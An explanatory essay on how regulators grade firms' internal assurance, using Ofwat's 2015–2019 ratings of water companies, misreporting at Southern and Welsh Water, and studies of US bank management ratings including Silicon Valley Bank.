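# How regulators rate firms' internal assurance, how firms game the rating, and whether AI developers could be rated this way

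## What does it mean to rate a firm's own assurance?

Thames Water, which supplies London, reported that it had missed its leakage target for 2016–17. Ofwat is the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales. In November 2017 it graded how Thames Water checked and explained its figures, and put the company in the lowest of three categories.

Ofwat announced an automatic penalty of £8.55 million, the most the rules allowed, for the missed leakage target. The grade was a separate matter and concerned the company's reporting. According to Thames Water's *Statement of Risks, Strengths and Weaknesses & Draft Assurance Plans* (2018), Ofwat objected to errors in the company's annual performance report and to its thin commentary on missed targets, including leakage. The company also conceded that it had been slow to publish corrections. None of these criticisms concerned the leakage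 estimate itself.

*Assurance* means the checks a firm makes, or pays others to make, so that people outside it can rely on its claims about performance or safety. An *assurance rating* is a regulator's grade for the quality of those checks. Firms with good grades usually get more freedom, and those with poor grades get more scrutiny. Under *conditional certification*, a regulator approves a firm's own assurance, and the approval gives the firm more freedom for as long as it keeps meeting set conditions. Regulators have tried versions of these ideas in water, banking, medical software and aviation. The ideas also bear on the newer question of how far a government can rely on the safety checks that AI developers run on their own models.

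### Why regulators grade the checking

Leakage is a good example of the difficulty because nobody can measure it directly. Ofwat's *Leakage Reporting Methodology* (2026) describes how companies estimate it. They subtract the water they deliver from the water they put into the network, using samples to estimate part of the consumption because many homes have no meter. They then make a second estimate from the flow into small districts at night, when customers use least, and reconcile the two statistically. The confidence intervals on the night-flow estimates range from 8% at some companies to 25% at others, which worries Ofwat because the method should be much the same everywhere. The regulator receives a figure in megalitres a day, to one decimal place, which it can't judge without knowing something about how the company produced it.

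People inside a firm know things that its regulator does not. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of a medical director at a drug company who suspected that a scientist had run 10 safety trials and made up the results of another 90. The director could quietly check how many animals had been taken from the store and how much of the drug had been used. A government inspector asking the same questions would have alerted the scientist, who could then have poured enough of the drug down the sink to match the claimed number of trials.

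A government also could not, on any plausible budget, repeat every check a large industry makes. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the head office of an American drug company sent three inspectors to one Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with warning. They also report that an American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while the government's own inspectors reached 5.5% of the dealers outside the association the year after. These numbers are old and come from cases that suit the argument, but the point about budgets doesn't depend on them.

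A firm may be better able than its regulator to check itself but unwilling to do so, which Ayres and Braithwaite call the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation. A firm left alone will fix the problems that cost it money and tend to ignore the rest. So the regulator needs a way to use the firm's knowledge without simply trusting the firm.

### Two ideas behind the schemes

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. A technology rule specifies the equipment or steps a firm must use, and a performance rule specifies the result it must reach. *Management-based regulation* requires the firm to do its own planning, which means finding its hazards, choosing and monitoring controls, and correcting failures. Performance rules work when government can measure results easily, and technology rules work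 when firms resemble one another. The case for regulating planning is strongest where results are hard to measure and firms differ, as in food processing. American meat plants, for example, must identify the points where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and record whether they stayed within it.

Requiring a firm to plan can be enough if the firm would gain from carrying out the plan. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm learns how much it would gain only after it has paid for the planning. If it expects to gain less than the planning costs, it has no financial reason to plan voluntarily. But if carrying out the plan would turn out to be profitable, the regulator need only require the planning, because the firm will then follow the plan out of self-interest. Massachusetts relied on this when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less,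 but didn't require them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, though the figure is self-reported and "at least some" could mean very little.

The harder case is when M is negative and the firm has to do something that benefits only the public. Coglianese and Lazer think this case is the most common. Suppose that planning has a 10% chance of revealing a saving of $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning reveals a hazard that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on. E(M) drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. A regulator who wants firms to act on what they find therefore also has to watch how hard they search. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private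 Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash accordingly say that the approach can do some good, but they doubt that the gains are large or reliable enough to make it the main tool of environmental protection.

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed enforced self-regulation as a way to control corporate crime, and the 1992 book reworked the idea. The government requires each firm to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and the firm then polices itself through an independent compliance group. The self-regulation is "enforced" both because the state requires it and because the state can punish a firm for breaking the rules it wrote. If management overrules the compliance group, the group's director must report it to the agency or face criminal liability. Government inspectors mainly check whether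 the compliance group is independent, efficient and tough, but they still directly inspect firms too small to have one.

Neither idea needs a grade, since a regulator could demand plans or rules from every firm and treat them all alike. Grading becomes necessary under the wider argument of *Responsive Regulation* that an agency should tighten or relax its intervention according to how well private regulation is working. To do this, the agency has to distinguish firms that regulate themselves well from those that don't. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash call a government in this position a "meta-regulator", which directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

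### The parts of a scheme

Any scheme for rating assurance has four parts: criteria, evidence, a grade and a consequence.

The criteria define what counts as good assurance, and they can be very loose or quite specific. Massachusetts asked firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents listed eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Coglianese and Lazer argue that loose criteria make it hard for inspectors to judge firms consistently and easier for firms to win inspectors over, while tight criteria take away the flexibility that was the reason for regulating management.

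Evidence is whatever the *assessor* looks at, the assessor being the regulator's own staff, a hired auditor or a licensed private body. It may include records, site visits, and the firm's *assurance plan*, a statement of which claims it will check, how, when and by whom. The quality of evidence varies enormously. In the first years of the American food-safety rules, inspectors visited fish processors once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of the visits that line wasn't running, so the inspector read the paperwork. (Even on that evidence, most processors' plans still failed to comply three years in.)

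A grade summarises the evidence as a category, and the consequence is what that category changes for the firm. Under the scheme that caught Thames Water, every company had to carry out certain checks regardless of grade, called the *baseline requirements*. A company in Ofwat's top category could decide what assurance to do beyond these, while one in the bottom category had to publish assurance plans for everything it reported. Consequence and evidence depend on each other. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm responds to the expected penalty, which the regulator can raise by detecting more or by punishing harder. A severe consequence would achieve little if nobody could assess the grade properly.

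### Ratings of other things

Regulators also rate results. Ofwat's *Addressing water company performance* (2023) sorted companies into leading, average and lagging on measures that included leakage, pollution incidents and customer service, and rated none as leading in 2022–23. Such ratings differ from ratings of assurance, because a company can leak badly but report it accurately, or publish a flattering figure based on a poor estimate. However, Ofwat's *Water Company Performance Report 2024-25* took its data from the companies' own annual reports, so the reliability of its comparison depended on the assurance behind those reports.

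Rating a firm's assurance also differs from approving a product, which settles whether that product may go on sale. An assurance rating applies to the organisation and can carry over to products it hasn't made yet. In a meat plant, for example, an inspector who looks at and smells a carcass is judging that carcass, while an official who reviews the plant's hazard plan is judging how the plant catches contamination, including in meat no official will ever see. In industries where products change quickly, applying the rating to future products accounts for most of its appeal and most of its risk.

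Private certification looks more like a regulator's rating. A company that adopts ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, may hire an auditor to certify that its systems conform. But the company chooses whether to be certified, and it picks and pays the auditor. Coglianese and Lazer suspect this gives the auditor some incentive to be a little lax. A regulator can use private assessors and still control the scheme. Massachusetts, for example, required a state-authorised planner to certify each toxics plan against the state's criteria.

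### Improvement, gaming and misreporting

A firm can earn a better grade by getting better at checking. One quality manager told Braithwaite about laboratory staff at a drug company who almost always found the product at full strength. The manager suspected that if a test came out at 80%, they would assume a mistake and write down 100%, and so began slipping understrength samples into the tests to see whether the staff would catch them. A check like this makes the firm's figures more trustworthy even if no regulator hears of it.

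*Gaming* is effort that raises the grade without making the firm's claims more accurate or its operations safer. Coglianese and Lazer describe how it might go in food safety. A company writing its hazard plan may see no advantage in listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot for themselves, especially one that would be expensive to fix. Everything in the plan is true, the plan looks complete, and the food is no safer. They offer this as reasoning about incentives and don't document a case, but the reasoning is uncomfortable, because the hazards that only the firm has the expertise to find are the same ones it can most easily leave out. Gaming may be lawful; here it would depend on what the rule requires a plan to contain. (Formal models of gaming compare the cost of improving with the cost of merely appearing to.)

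*Misreporting* means giving the regulator information that the firm knows, or should know, to be false. Welsh Water misreported its leakage. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, the company's own investigation found that it had left complicated leakage models to junior staff who lacked training and did not grasp the size of the adjustments they were making. The investigation found no evidence that executives had deliberately misreported anything. But it also found that the company had information that should have raised questions about the reported values, so this counts as misreporting even if nobody lied. A penalty for false statements gives a firm reason to check its numbers but has no effect on a plan in which every statement is true, so the two problems need different remedies.

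### Goodhart's law

Gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that once people have a reason to push a measure up, it stops being a good guide to what it stood for. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Braithwaite's proposal contains a measure that could fail in this way. He wanted government auditors to pay particular attention to how many violators each company had disciplined. A high number might well indicate a tough compliance group if the company didn't know about the test, but a company that knew could raise its number by disciplining more people for trifles.

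The problem is worse for processes than for results. If a firm games a measure of its results, somebody may still observe the result another way. For example, English and Welsh water companies have funding to install 10.4 million smart meters between 2025 and 2030. The readings will replace some of the estimates of household consumption on which leakage figures now rest, and should expose estimates that were badly wrong. Later evidence seldom reveals the value of a good process. A chemical plant with a careless hazard analysis may run for decades without an accident, and a careful plant may have one next year, so accident records are slow to expose a mistaken grade. Regulators also turn to management-based rules mostly where results are hard to measure, so they end up grading processes in the industries where they are least able to check the grades.

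Assessors in that position tend to judge what they can see. The US Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but Coglianese and Lazer, drawing on a 2002 review by Congress's audit office, report that these inspectors could evaluate only whether a plant was carrying out its hazard plan. They could not evaluate the plan's design, so a plant could keep a clean record by following a bad plan until its plan was reviewed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

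## How did Ofwat grade water companies' assurance?

Thames Water's 2017 grade came from the Company Monitoring Framework, which Ofwat (2015) introduced to oversee the information that the 18 largest water companies in England and Wales gave their customers. Ofwat meant the framework to cover 2015 to 2020, and published the last grades in January 2019. The framework applied to anything Ofwat required a company to publish or report after 1 April 2015, if Ofwat had given enough notice. This included the annual performance report, in which a company sets out whether it met its targets and what rewards or penalties follow.

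Ofwat first sorted the companies by their past record. Ofwat said it gave the most weight to the information they had supplied for the 2014 price review. (In a price review, held every five years, Ofwat decides what companies may charge and what service they must provide.) Ofwat then reassessed the companies three times, publishing the results in November 2016, November 2017 and January 2019.

### What Ofwat looked at

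Thomas Handysides, an Ofwat official, said in 2016 that his colleagues had gone through companies' published information looking for "warning signs" of poor processes. Ofwat therefore judged a company's checks largely by the resulting documents. It divided its assessment into separate tests, and on each one a company could exceed expectations, meet them, or raise minor or serious concerns.

South Staffs Water's *Assurance Plan 2017* (2017) reproduces Ofwat's comments on the company from the first round. On financial monitoring, Ofwat found that the company had calculated its net debt by the definition in its loan agreements instead of Ofwat's, and had not fully disclosed its dividends to its parent company. The company had to resubmit the data, but Ofwat recorded minor concerns because the company had otherwise largely followed the guidance. On outcomes, meaning performance against targets,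 Ofwat wanted the company to publish a statement from Monson Engineering, the outside firm that checked its figures.

Other tests covered the board and its declarations. Ofwat thought that the company's reports on pay and governance lacked detail, and that the company should have explained its group structure because its shareholding had changed significantly that year. The board had confirmed that it had adequate systems for meeting its legal obligations, but not that it was meeting all of them. Ofwat also called a note on tax "very brief" and thought its table could have been clearer.

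Only the comments on debt and dividends concerned wrong or incomplete figures. The rest were about what the company disclosed and how it explained itself. South Staffs exceeded expectations in one area, for a thorough summary of its own data checks. Disclosures and explanations matter to customers trying to understand a company, but a company can improve most of them without measuring anything more accurately.

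### From marks to a category

Ofwat decided each company's category by judging which weaknesses mattered, so a company could not work out its grade by counting its marks. Katey Pigden reported in Utility Week that Thames met expectations on many of the measures in 2017. It still fell to the lowest category because Ofwat thought its problems with financial monitoring and outcomes outweighed the rest. Handysides wrote that Ofwat had no concerns about most of what it examined at two companies that lost the top category in 2016, but that they had not met the high standard it set.

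Ofwat could also act outside the regular rounds, as it did when it moved Bristol Water down to the lowest category. Its original policy was that a company should stay there for 18 months, but it later shortened this period to 12.

The three categories were *self-assurance*, *targeted assurance* and *prescribed assurance*. Self-assurance companies chose their own extra checks, but their boards had to sign off the assurance, disclose the audit procedures and summarise the findings. A targeted company also had to examine the risks, strengths and weaknesses of its information with customers and other interested parties, and publish a statement on them each autumn. It then drafted assurance plans for the weak areas and consulted on them before finalising them. A prescribed company needed such plans for everything it reported, and had to get independent external assurance where the information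 was most significant or the risk to customers was greatest. Welsh Water's *Our Assurance Framework* describes targeted companies as losing discretion over some areas of assurance, and prescribed companies as losing it over many.

Consultation added little to South Staffs Water's assurance plan. The Consumer Council for Water, which represents customers, asked the company to reorder some sections, add web links and explain an abbreviation. The Environment Agency and the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which might have noticed an implausible figure about rivers or tap water, sent no comments. Ofwat's assessment did change the plan, because the company adopted the regulator's criticisms as its targeted areas. Otherwise, the company scored the risks itself and used the scores to decide how strong each check should be. For instance, it rated a return of cost data as medium risk and assigned the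 check to its parent group's internal auditors.

### Three rounds of results

In the first round, Ofwat (2016) announced that three companies had moved up to the top category and four had moved down. The table combines that announcement with the later moves reported by Pigden for 2017 and by The Water Report's *Ofwat ranks United Utilities and Welsh Water as most trusted on information* (2019) for the final round. Hafren Dyfrdwy succeeded Dee Valley Water.

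| Company | November 2016 | November 2017 | January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Utilities | Self-assurance | Self-assurance | Self-assurance |
| South East | Self-assurance | Self-assurance | Targeted |
| Severn Trent | Self-assurance | Targeted | Targeted |
| Northumbrian | Targeted | Self-assurance | Targeted |
| Welsh Water | Targeted | Targeted | Self-assurance |
| Anglian | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted |
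| Portsmouth | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted |
| SES | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted |
| South Staffs | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted |
| South West | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted |
| Wessex | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted |
| Thames | Targeted | Prescribed | Targeted |
| Affinity | Targeted | Targeted | Prescribed |
| Yorkshire | Prescribed | Targeted | Targeted |
| Bristol | Prescribed | Prescribed | Targeted |
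| Dee Valley / Hafren Dyfrdwy | Prescribed | Prescribed | Prescribed |
| Southern | Prescribed | Prescribed | Prescribed |
| Total: self-assurance / targeted / prescribed | 3 / 10 / 4 | 3 / 10 / 4 | 2 / 12 / 3 |

Eight of the 17 companies changed category at least once between the first round and the last, always by one step. Northumbrian and Thames each moved and then moved back. Four companies held the top category in 2016 or 2017, and by January 2019 only United Utilities still had it.

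Some of the rating changes probably reflected real changes at the companies. Ofwat downgraded Thames after what it called a series of errors in the company's published financial information, and Thames Water's *Final Assurance Plans* links the company's upgrade in January 2019 to action it had taken. South Staffs corrected its accounts and agreed to publish its outside assessor's findings.

But the standard, or at least the evidence, also changed. An Ofwat spokesperson told Pigden in 2017 that more companies were meeting expectations, yet the split between the categories was the same as the year before. Either Ofwat had made its standard stricter, or the improvements were too small or too scattered to move more companies up a category. The final round mainly covered reporting for 2017–18, but according to The Water Report it also took in information on charges and the data in companies' new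 business plans. A company could therefore have dropped a category even if its annual reporting was as good as before.

It is harder to tell how much of the change in ratings was noise. If several companies are close to the threshold for the top rating, small differences in what assessors notice will put some above it one year and below it the next. That would explain why three of the four top-rated companies lost that rating, though they may also have become careless. To distinguish between these explanations, Ofwat would have needed a second team to grade the same companies without seeing the first team's marks. Companies that stayed at the same end of the scale for three rounds are better evidence of a real difference than any single move in the middle.

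Even the top grade did not guarantee accurate figures. Welsh Water rose to self-assurance, the top grade, in January 2019, and its own investigation later found untrained junior staff running its leakage models. The grade may have been fair when Ofwat gave it, since checks can deteriorate. But it covered the quality of Welsh Water's assurance in general, and a regulator relying on it would have looked less closely at the company afterwards.

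### Assurance and the price reviews

Permission to choose their own checks was a modest reward for companies compared with what they could gain in the 2019 price review, which set what they could earn from 2020. In November 2016, Ofwat told companies that they would have to demonstrate high-quality information and assurance to get the best status, which came with a streamlined review. A year later, Utility Week judged that companies in the lowest category had no realistic hope of getting that status.

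Ofwat published its last assurance ratings on the same day as its first verdict on the business plans. Utility Week (2019) reported that companies on the *fast track* received a financial benefit and an early decision, while those on the *slow track* had more work to do. Companies under *significant scrutiny* had to rework their plans substantially and resubmit them. Ofwat placed all three prescribed companies and Thames under significant scrutiny. The fast-track companies were United Utilities and two targeted companies, Severn Trent and South West. Welsh Water, which had a top rating for assurance, was on the slow track.

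The match between the lowest assurance ratings and the lowest plan grades is limited evidence that the ratings were meaningful, because the two were not independent. Ofwat considered the assurance rating when grading the plan and data from the plan when rating assurance, so a company that submitted a sloppy plan could be marked down twice for the same fault.

Ofwat also graded each plan from A to D on "securing confidence and assurance". Utility Week reported one A, three Bs, eleven Cs and two Ds. One of the Ds went to Anglian, which the magazine found puzzling. Only one other company received a D, so at least two of the three prescribed companies must have done better than Anglian on this test, even though Ofwat rated Anglian's assurance above theirs on the same day. The tests covered different material, but the two results would have made it somewhat hard for a company to judge how good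 its assurance was.

For the next price review, Ofwat graded plans under a new scheme, the Quality and Ambition Assessment, and found Southern Water's plan of October 2023 inadequate. Southern later took its settlement to the Competition and Markets Authority, which hears appeals against Ofwat's price decisions. In its reply, *Southern Water's statement of case*, Ofwat explained that the plan as a whole had not met its minimum expectations. It accepted that Southern had made progress by August 2024, and its final decision no longer classed the plan as inadequate. The grade applied to a document, which Southern could rewrite in ten months, but a company's record of reliable reporting takes longer to repair. Southern's record was the worst in the industry.

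### Misreporting at Southern Water

Southern treats sewage at 365 works, about 300 of which have permits with numerical limits on what they may discharge. Until 2009 the Environment Agency took samples to check whether each works was within its limits. The companies then became responsible for the sampling, so the regulators came to depend on each company to check itself.

Southern's staff exploited a gap in the sampling rules (Ofwat, 2019). If a works had no treated wastewater flowing when the sampler arrived, the missed sample counted as a pass under the self-monitoring programme and nobody had to take another. Staff worked out when samplers were coming and stopped the flow by taking wastewater away in tankers, recirculating it inside the works, diverting it early into storm tanks or switching off the pumping stations that fed the site. They could predict the dates easily because a sample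 under a separate European programme usually gave them 24 hours' notice.

Southern later reviewed 584 occasions between 2010 and 2017 on which it had recorded no flow. It classed 99 as highly probable fakes and another 71 as probable ones. If both groups are counted, 12 works failed their limits in 2013–14, compared with the five Southern had reported. The false figures saved the company about £75 million in penalties under the price reviews, roughly £58 million for 2010–15 and £16.8 million for 2015–16. Ofwat concluded that the misreporting was deliberate and that senior managers had taken part.

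In April 2016 Southern Water's chief executive told the board that only two treatment works had failed, the best result in 15 years, and credited operational practice and targeted investment. Ofwat later asked for details of the initiatives behind an improvement that managers had reported to the board in 2014, and Southern could not find any. The division that ran the treatment works also audited the sites and monitored their compliance, so nobody independent was challenging its figures. Ofwat thought the external assurance was poorly targeted. An auditor who traced the published figures back to the sampling records would probably have found that they matched, because staff had interfered with the flow before anyone took a sample.

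The order of events doesn't support crediting the rating with catching Southern, even though Southern was in the lowest assurance category in all three published rounds. The Environment Agency was already investigating possible permit breaches by July 2016. On 30 November 2016, Ofwat moved Southern down to prescribed assurance, citing concerns about how it assured its data. In December, the Environment Agency told Ofwat that it was investigating problems with Southern's compliance data, and Ofwat traces its own investigation to that message. Ofwat sent Southern a legal demand for documents in June 2017. Southern found the sampling irregularities in November 2017 while retrieving old emails to answer the demand, and told Ofwat about them in March 2018.

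An environmental regulator's investigation and a compulsory search through emails exposed the misreporting. The rating deserves some credit, because Ofwat had marked down Southern's assurance before the Environment Agency's message, and the assurance did turn out to be weak. But Ofwat gave only general reasons, and there is no sign that it suspected tampering with samples. Ofwat's first ratings also put Southern above the bottom category, although by then staff had been faking results for about five years and Ofwat had fined the company in 2008 for deliberately misreporting customer service data.

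There is also no evidence that a year of prescribed assurance uncovered the fraud. Southern said in its 2016–17 report that outside assurers would begin re-examining its environmental data in August 2017, but the emails exposed the practice. In December 2017 Pigden quoted Southern as saying that Ofwat's latest assessment had recognised the company's "significant progress" over the past year.

Ofwat settled the case with Southern in October 2019 for about £126 million. It thought a fine of £37.7 million was appropriate, which was 6.7% of Southern's yearly wastewater revenue and higher, relative to the company's size, than any fine it had imposed before. It cut the fine to £3 million because Southern agreed to pay customers back. The rebates were £91.2 million for the penalties Southern had avoided and the delay in paying them, plus £31.7 million in place of a larger fine. Nearly three quarters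 of the total was therefore money Southern should have given up anyway.

The settlement also required Southern to make sampling dates less predictable, separate the people who scheduled samples from those who ran the works, and send Ofwat an external report on its assurance. Ian McAulay, the chief executive, told James Wallin that many of Ofwat's findings were "unpalatable" and said the company had made progress over the previous two years. Southern's reforms included a separate compliance directorate to check the operating teams, as part of a structure called three lines of defence. Having this structure does not by itself prove that a company's data are good. Thames Water's *Final assurance plans 2016-17* also promised three lines of defence, and Thames dropped to the lowest category in 2017.

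### After the ratings stopped

Ofwat had ended the ratings by the time the Southern case was settled. Karma Loveday reported in August 2019 that Ofwat would publish no more assessments under the framework. Ofwat wanted to look at companies "in the round", including their finances, operations, governance and culture, and planned to set out a new strategy that autumn. It announced this about two months after proposing Southern's penalty, but did not say that the ratings had failed or that the Southern case had prompted the change.

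The baseline requirements remained, and Ofwat said it would rely on spot checks, closer reviews of particular subjects and demands that companies correct errors and gaps. After proposing Southern's penalty, it had also written to every company, asking each to assure itself that nothing similar could happen there. Some companies continued the old routine. For example, SES Water's *Company monitoring framework* includes an assurance plan for 2020–21 that covers customer charges and the annual performance report. A copy of Ofwat's *Information and assurance* archived in June 2026 still described the yearly assessments in the present tense, more than seven years after the last one.

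Attention has since moved from the quality of companies' reports to the condition of their pipes and treatment works, which was also an issue in the Southern case. Southern's own review found 991 problems at 245 works, from broken monitors to storm tanks full of debris, and Ofwat noted that the company could not explain why it had missed them. A regulator that relies on missed targets learns about a neglected pump only after the pump has failed. Oxera's *A New Approach to Performance and Supervision* (2025) argues that Ofwat intervened too late because its monitoring looked backwards.

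One response is to control maintenance funding more tightly. The Independent Water Commission, a review set up by the British and Welsh governments, recommended ring-fencing more of this funding and tying it to specified work. Ofwat endorsed that approach in a submission to the Competition and Markets Authority, arguing that otherwise it is unclear what customers get for the extra cost. A regulator could then check whether a company had done the work it was paid for, without grading how well the company manages its assets.

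Another is *supervision*, in which a regulator follows each company continuously and adjusts how closely it watches. Supervision was still under discussion when Grimshaw (2026), in *Introducing Effective Supervisory Regulation*, set out how a regulator might decide how closely to watch each company. Under his proposal, the regulator would assess operational performance, asset maintenance, expenditure and financial resilience separately, considering current performance, delivery against plans and future plans for each. The water company that commissioned the paper did not want the total burden of regulation to grow, so the paper also proposes simplifying parts of the existing rules. The quality of a company's own data is not one of the four categories, although a supervisor would need reliable data to judge any of them.

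## Do bank supervisors' ratings of management detect weak controls?

American bank supervisors have used a common rating system since 1979, according to Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. That record is much longer than Ofwat's, which covers only a few years of grades for water companies' assurance. But Ofwat published every grade, whereas bank ratings are secret and few researchers can study them.

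The system is called CAMELS after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank an overall, or composite, rating. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency share this work with state authorities. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) notes that many banks alternate between federal and state supervisors, so successive ratings of one bank may come from different agencies.

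The management component comes closest to an assurance rating. Under the current text, from 1996, examiners judge how well a bank's board and managers identify, measure, monitor and control its risks. They consider the bank's internal controls and audits, the accuracy of its information systems, and whether managers fix the problems that auditors and earlier examiners found. They also consider factors that have little to do with assurance, such as whether the bank has people ready to succeed its current managers.

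Only the Federal Reserve rates the holding companies that own banks. It has a separate system for large firms, mostly those with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve Board (2025) lists three components: capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Governance and controls covers the board, the managers of business lines, and the staff who check risks independently of them. The top two grades are Broadly Meets Expectations and Conditionally Meets Expectations. Deficient-1 means weaknesses put the firm's future soundness at significant risk but do not materially threaten its current condition. Deficient-2 means weaknesses threaten the firm's soundness now or have already made it unsound.

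A firm with poor ratings can lose its legal status as "well managed". Under the Bank Holding Company Act, that status requires a composite rating of 1 or 2, or the equivalent, and at least a satisfactory management rating where examiners give one. A well-managed firm can buy certain financial companies without asking the Federal Reserve first, and gets faster decisions on some applications. If the firm and all the banks it owns are well managed and have enough capital, it can enter businesses such as underwriting securities. A bank with a poor CAMELS rating also pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. Companies in Ofwat's top category gained far less, mainly the freedom to choose some of their own checks.

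Supervisors keep ratings secret because of how banks fund themselves. Beyhaghi and colleagues draw on a theory that banks must stay somewhat opaque for deposits to work as money, which depends on depositors not having to investigate the bank's loans. Examiners monitor the bank instead. A published downgrade could set off a run on a bank that might otherwise have recovered.

But keeping ratings secret makes lenient examiners hard to detect. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (July 2026), points out that a bank knows when examiners have been too harsh and can complain to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. The public usually learns that examiners were too lenient only when a bank fails. Some commenters on the latest reform proposal want regulators to publish composite ratings after 90 or 180 days, according to *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial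 Institutions Are Rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026).

### How much do examiners add?

Beyhaghi and colleagues work in the Federal Reserve System and had access to its confidential ratings. They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. They excluded ratings under the large-firm system because it has no numerical scale. About 81% of the composite ratings were a 1 or a 2.

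They first built a benchmark that predicts each rating from information available before the examination. The basic version uses the company's previous rating, its size and four financial ratios, and explains 72.5% of the variation in ratings. For publicly traded companies, the same variables explain 67.6%. Adding 28 more, including share returns and volatility, raises that only to 71%. (The paper's headline figure is 70 to 80%, somewhat higher than these results.)

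The researchers then rounded each prediction to a whole grade and compared it with the examiner's rating. The average gap, in either direction, was 0.219 of a grade. Since each gap is a whole number of grades, examiners must have given the predicted rating at least 78% of the time.

The 70 to 80% is an upper limit on what the public data in this model explain, and the true figure could be well below it. Beyhaghi and colleagues' conference slides describe the benchmark as public information, but its strongest predictor is the previous rating, which is confidential and contains whatever earlier examiners discovered. If an examiner finds weak controls one year and marks the bank down, and the controls are still weak the next year, the second rating will look predictable even though nobody using only public data could have predicted it. The result therefore doesn't show that public data could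 replace most of an examiner's work.

The part of a rating that the benchmark does not explain is a mixture of private information, judgement and error. Some of it does look like information, because ratings differed more from the benchmark when examiners could learn more about the bank. The average gap between rating and benchmark was about 15% smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank than when it was within 25 miles. It was 12% smaller when examiners worked off-site, an effect concentrated among privately held companies. Publicly traded companies, about which outsiders already know a good deal, had gaps about 20% smaller than others. Among banks that had changed examiner, distance still mattered but the effect of working off-site disappeared, perhaps because few banks switched between on-site and off-site examinations.

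Some of the variation in ratings depends on who examines the bank. Examiners whose ratings at other banks had averaged one grade harsher than predicted were about a quarter of a grade harsher at the next bank. Ratings also varied with the economy. They were most lenient during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when they reached 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted, and were 0.08 of a grade harsher than predicted in 2014. They were lenient again in the years before several banks failed in 2023. Part of the leniency measured during the crisis may have arisen because banks' accounts deteriorated faster than examiners updated their ratings.

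Unexpected ratings also predicted what banks did next. In the year after a rating one grade harsher than predicted, banks' assets fell by 5.9%. As a share of assets, loans fell by 2.1 percentage points and equity rose by 0.3 points. An unexpectedly lenient rating had little effect on most measures, but bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points of assets, against an average of 1.3%. When the researchers allowed for each examiner's usual toughness, the fall in the loan share shrank to 1.3 points, but the other results barely changed. They conclude that the response reflects private information as well as some examiners' severity.

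That conclusion is plausible but goes a little further than the evidence. A low rating brings restrictions and official pressure, so a bank that is marked down has strong reasons to shrink and raise capital even if the examiner was wrong. Adjusting for an examiner's usual toughness doesn't remove mistakes about a particular bank. The rise in bad loans is better evidence that the ratings contained real information, although a lenient rating could also have encouraged the bank to lend carelessly. Beyhaghi and colleagues contrast their approach with a parallel study by Agarwal and colleagues, *Noisy Experts?*, which treats similar variation mainly as examiners' discretion.

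The study also examined composite ratings, and it measured banks' behaviour rather than their failure. It makes a reasonable case that examiners add something, especially when they visit privately held banks, but it can't isolate how much of that comes from noticing weak controls. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a conference on bank regulation, claims more directly that weaknesses in governance and management often appear before financial trouble. The slides present this as a lesson from research but give no figures for how often weak controls lead to trouble.

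### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to start-ups and technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. The case is unusual because the Federal Reserve published many of its confidential examination documents afterwards, along with an internal review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision.

The review shows that examiners had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses, although they had rated its management satisfactory for several years. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how it managed the risk of running short of cash, including weaknesses in its stress tests and its plans for emergency funding. In May 2022 they issued three more, about board oversight, risk management and internal audit.

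Examiners did not lower the management rating to 3, or "fair", until August 2022, nine months after the liquidity findings and about seven months before the bank failed. They also rated governance and controls Deficient-1, so the bank no longer counted as well managed, but they did not rate capital or liquidity deficient. In November they issued a finding on interest-rate risk. The bank had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, roughly three times the average for its peers.

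So the ratings did detect weak controls, but examiners did not grasp how much danger the bank was in. According to Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, the bank had quadrupled in size within a few years. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and had given up its protection against rising rates. It also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

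Tarullo concludes from the published documents that examiners concentrated almost entirely on the bank's process for managing liquidity risk and neglected its actual liquidity. In July 2022, the bank did not hold the cash buffer its own stress test required. The examiners seem to have accepted management's explanation that the shortfall was "operational", and took no action. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that they were reassured by the bank's purchases of government-backed bonds. Those bonds were very unlikely to default, but the bank could no longer sell them for what it had paid.

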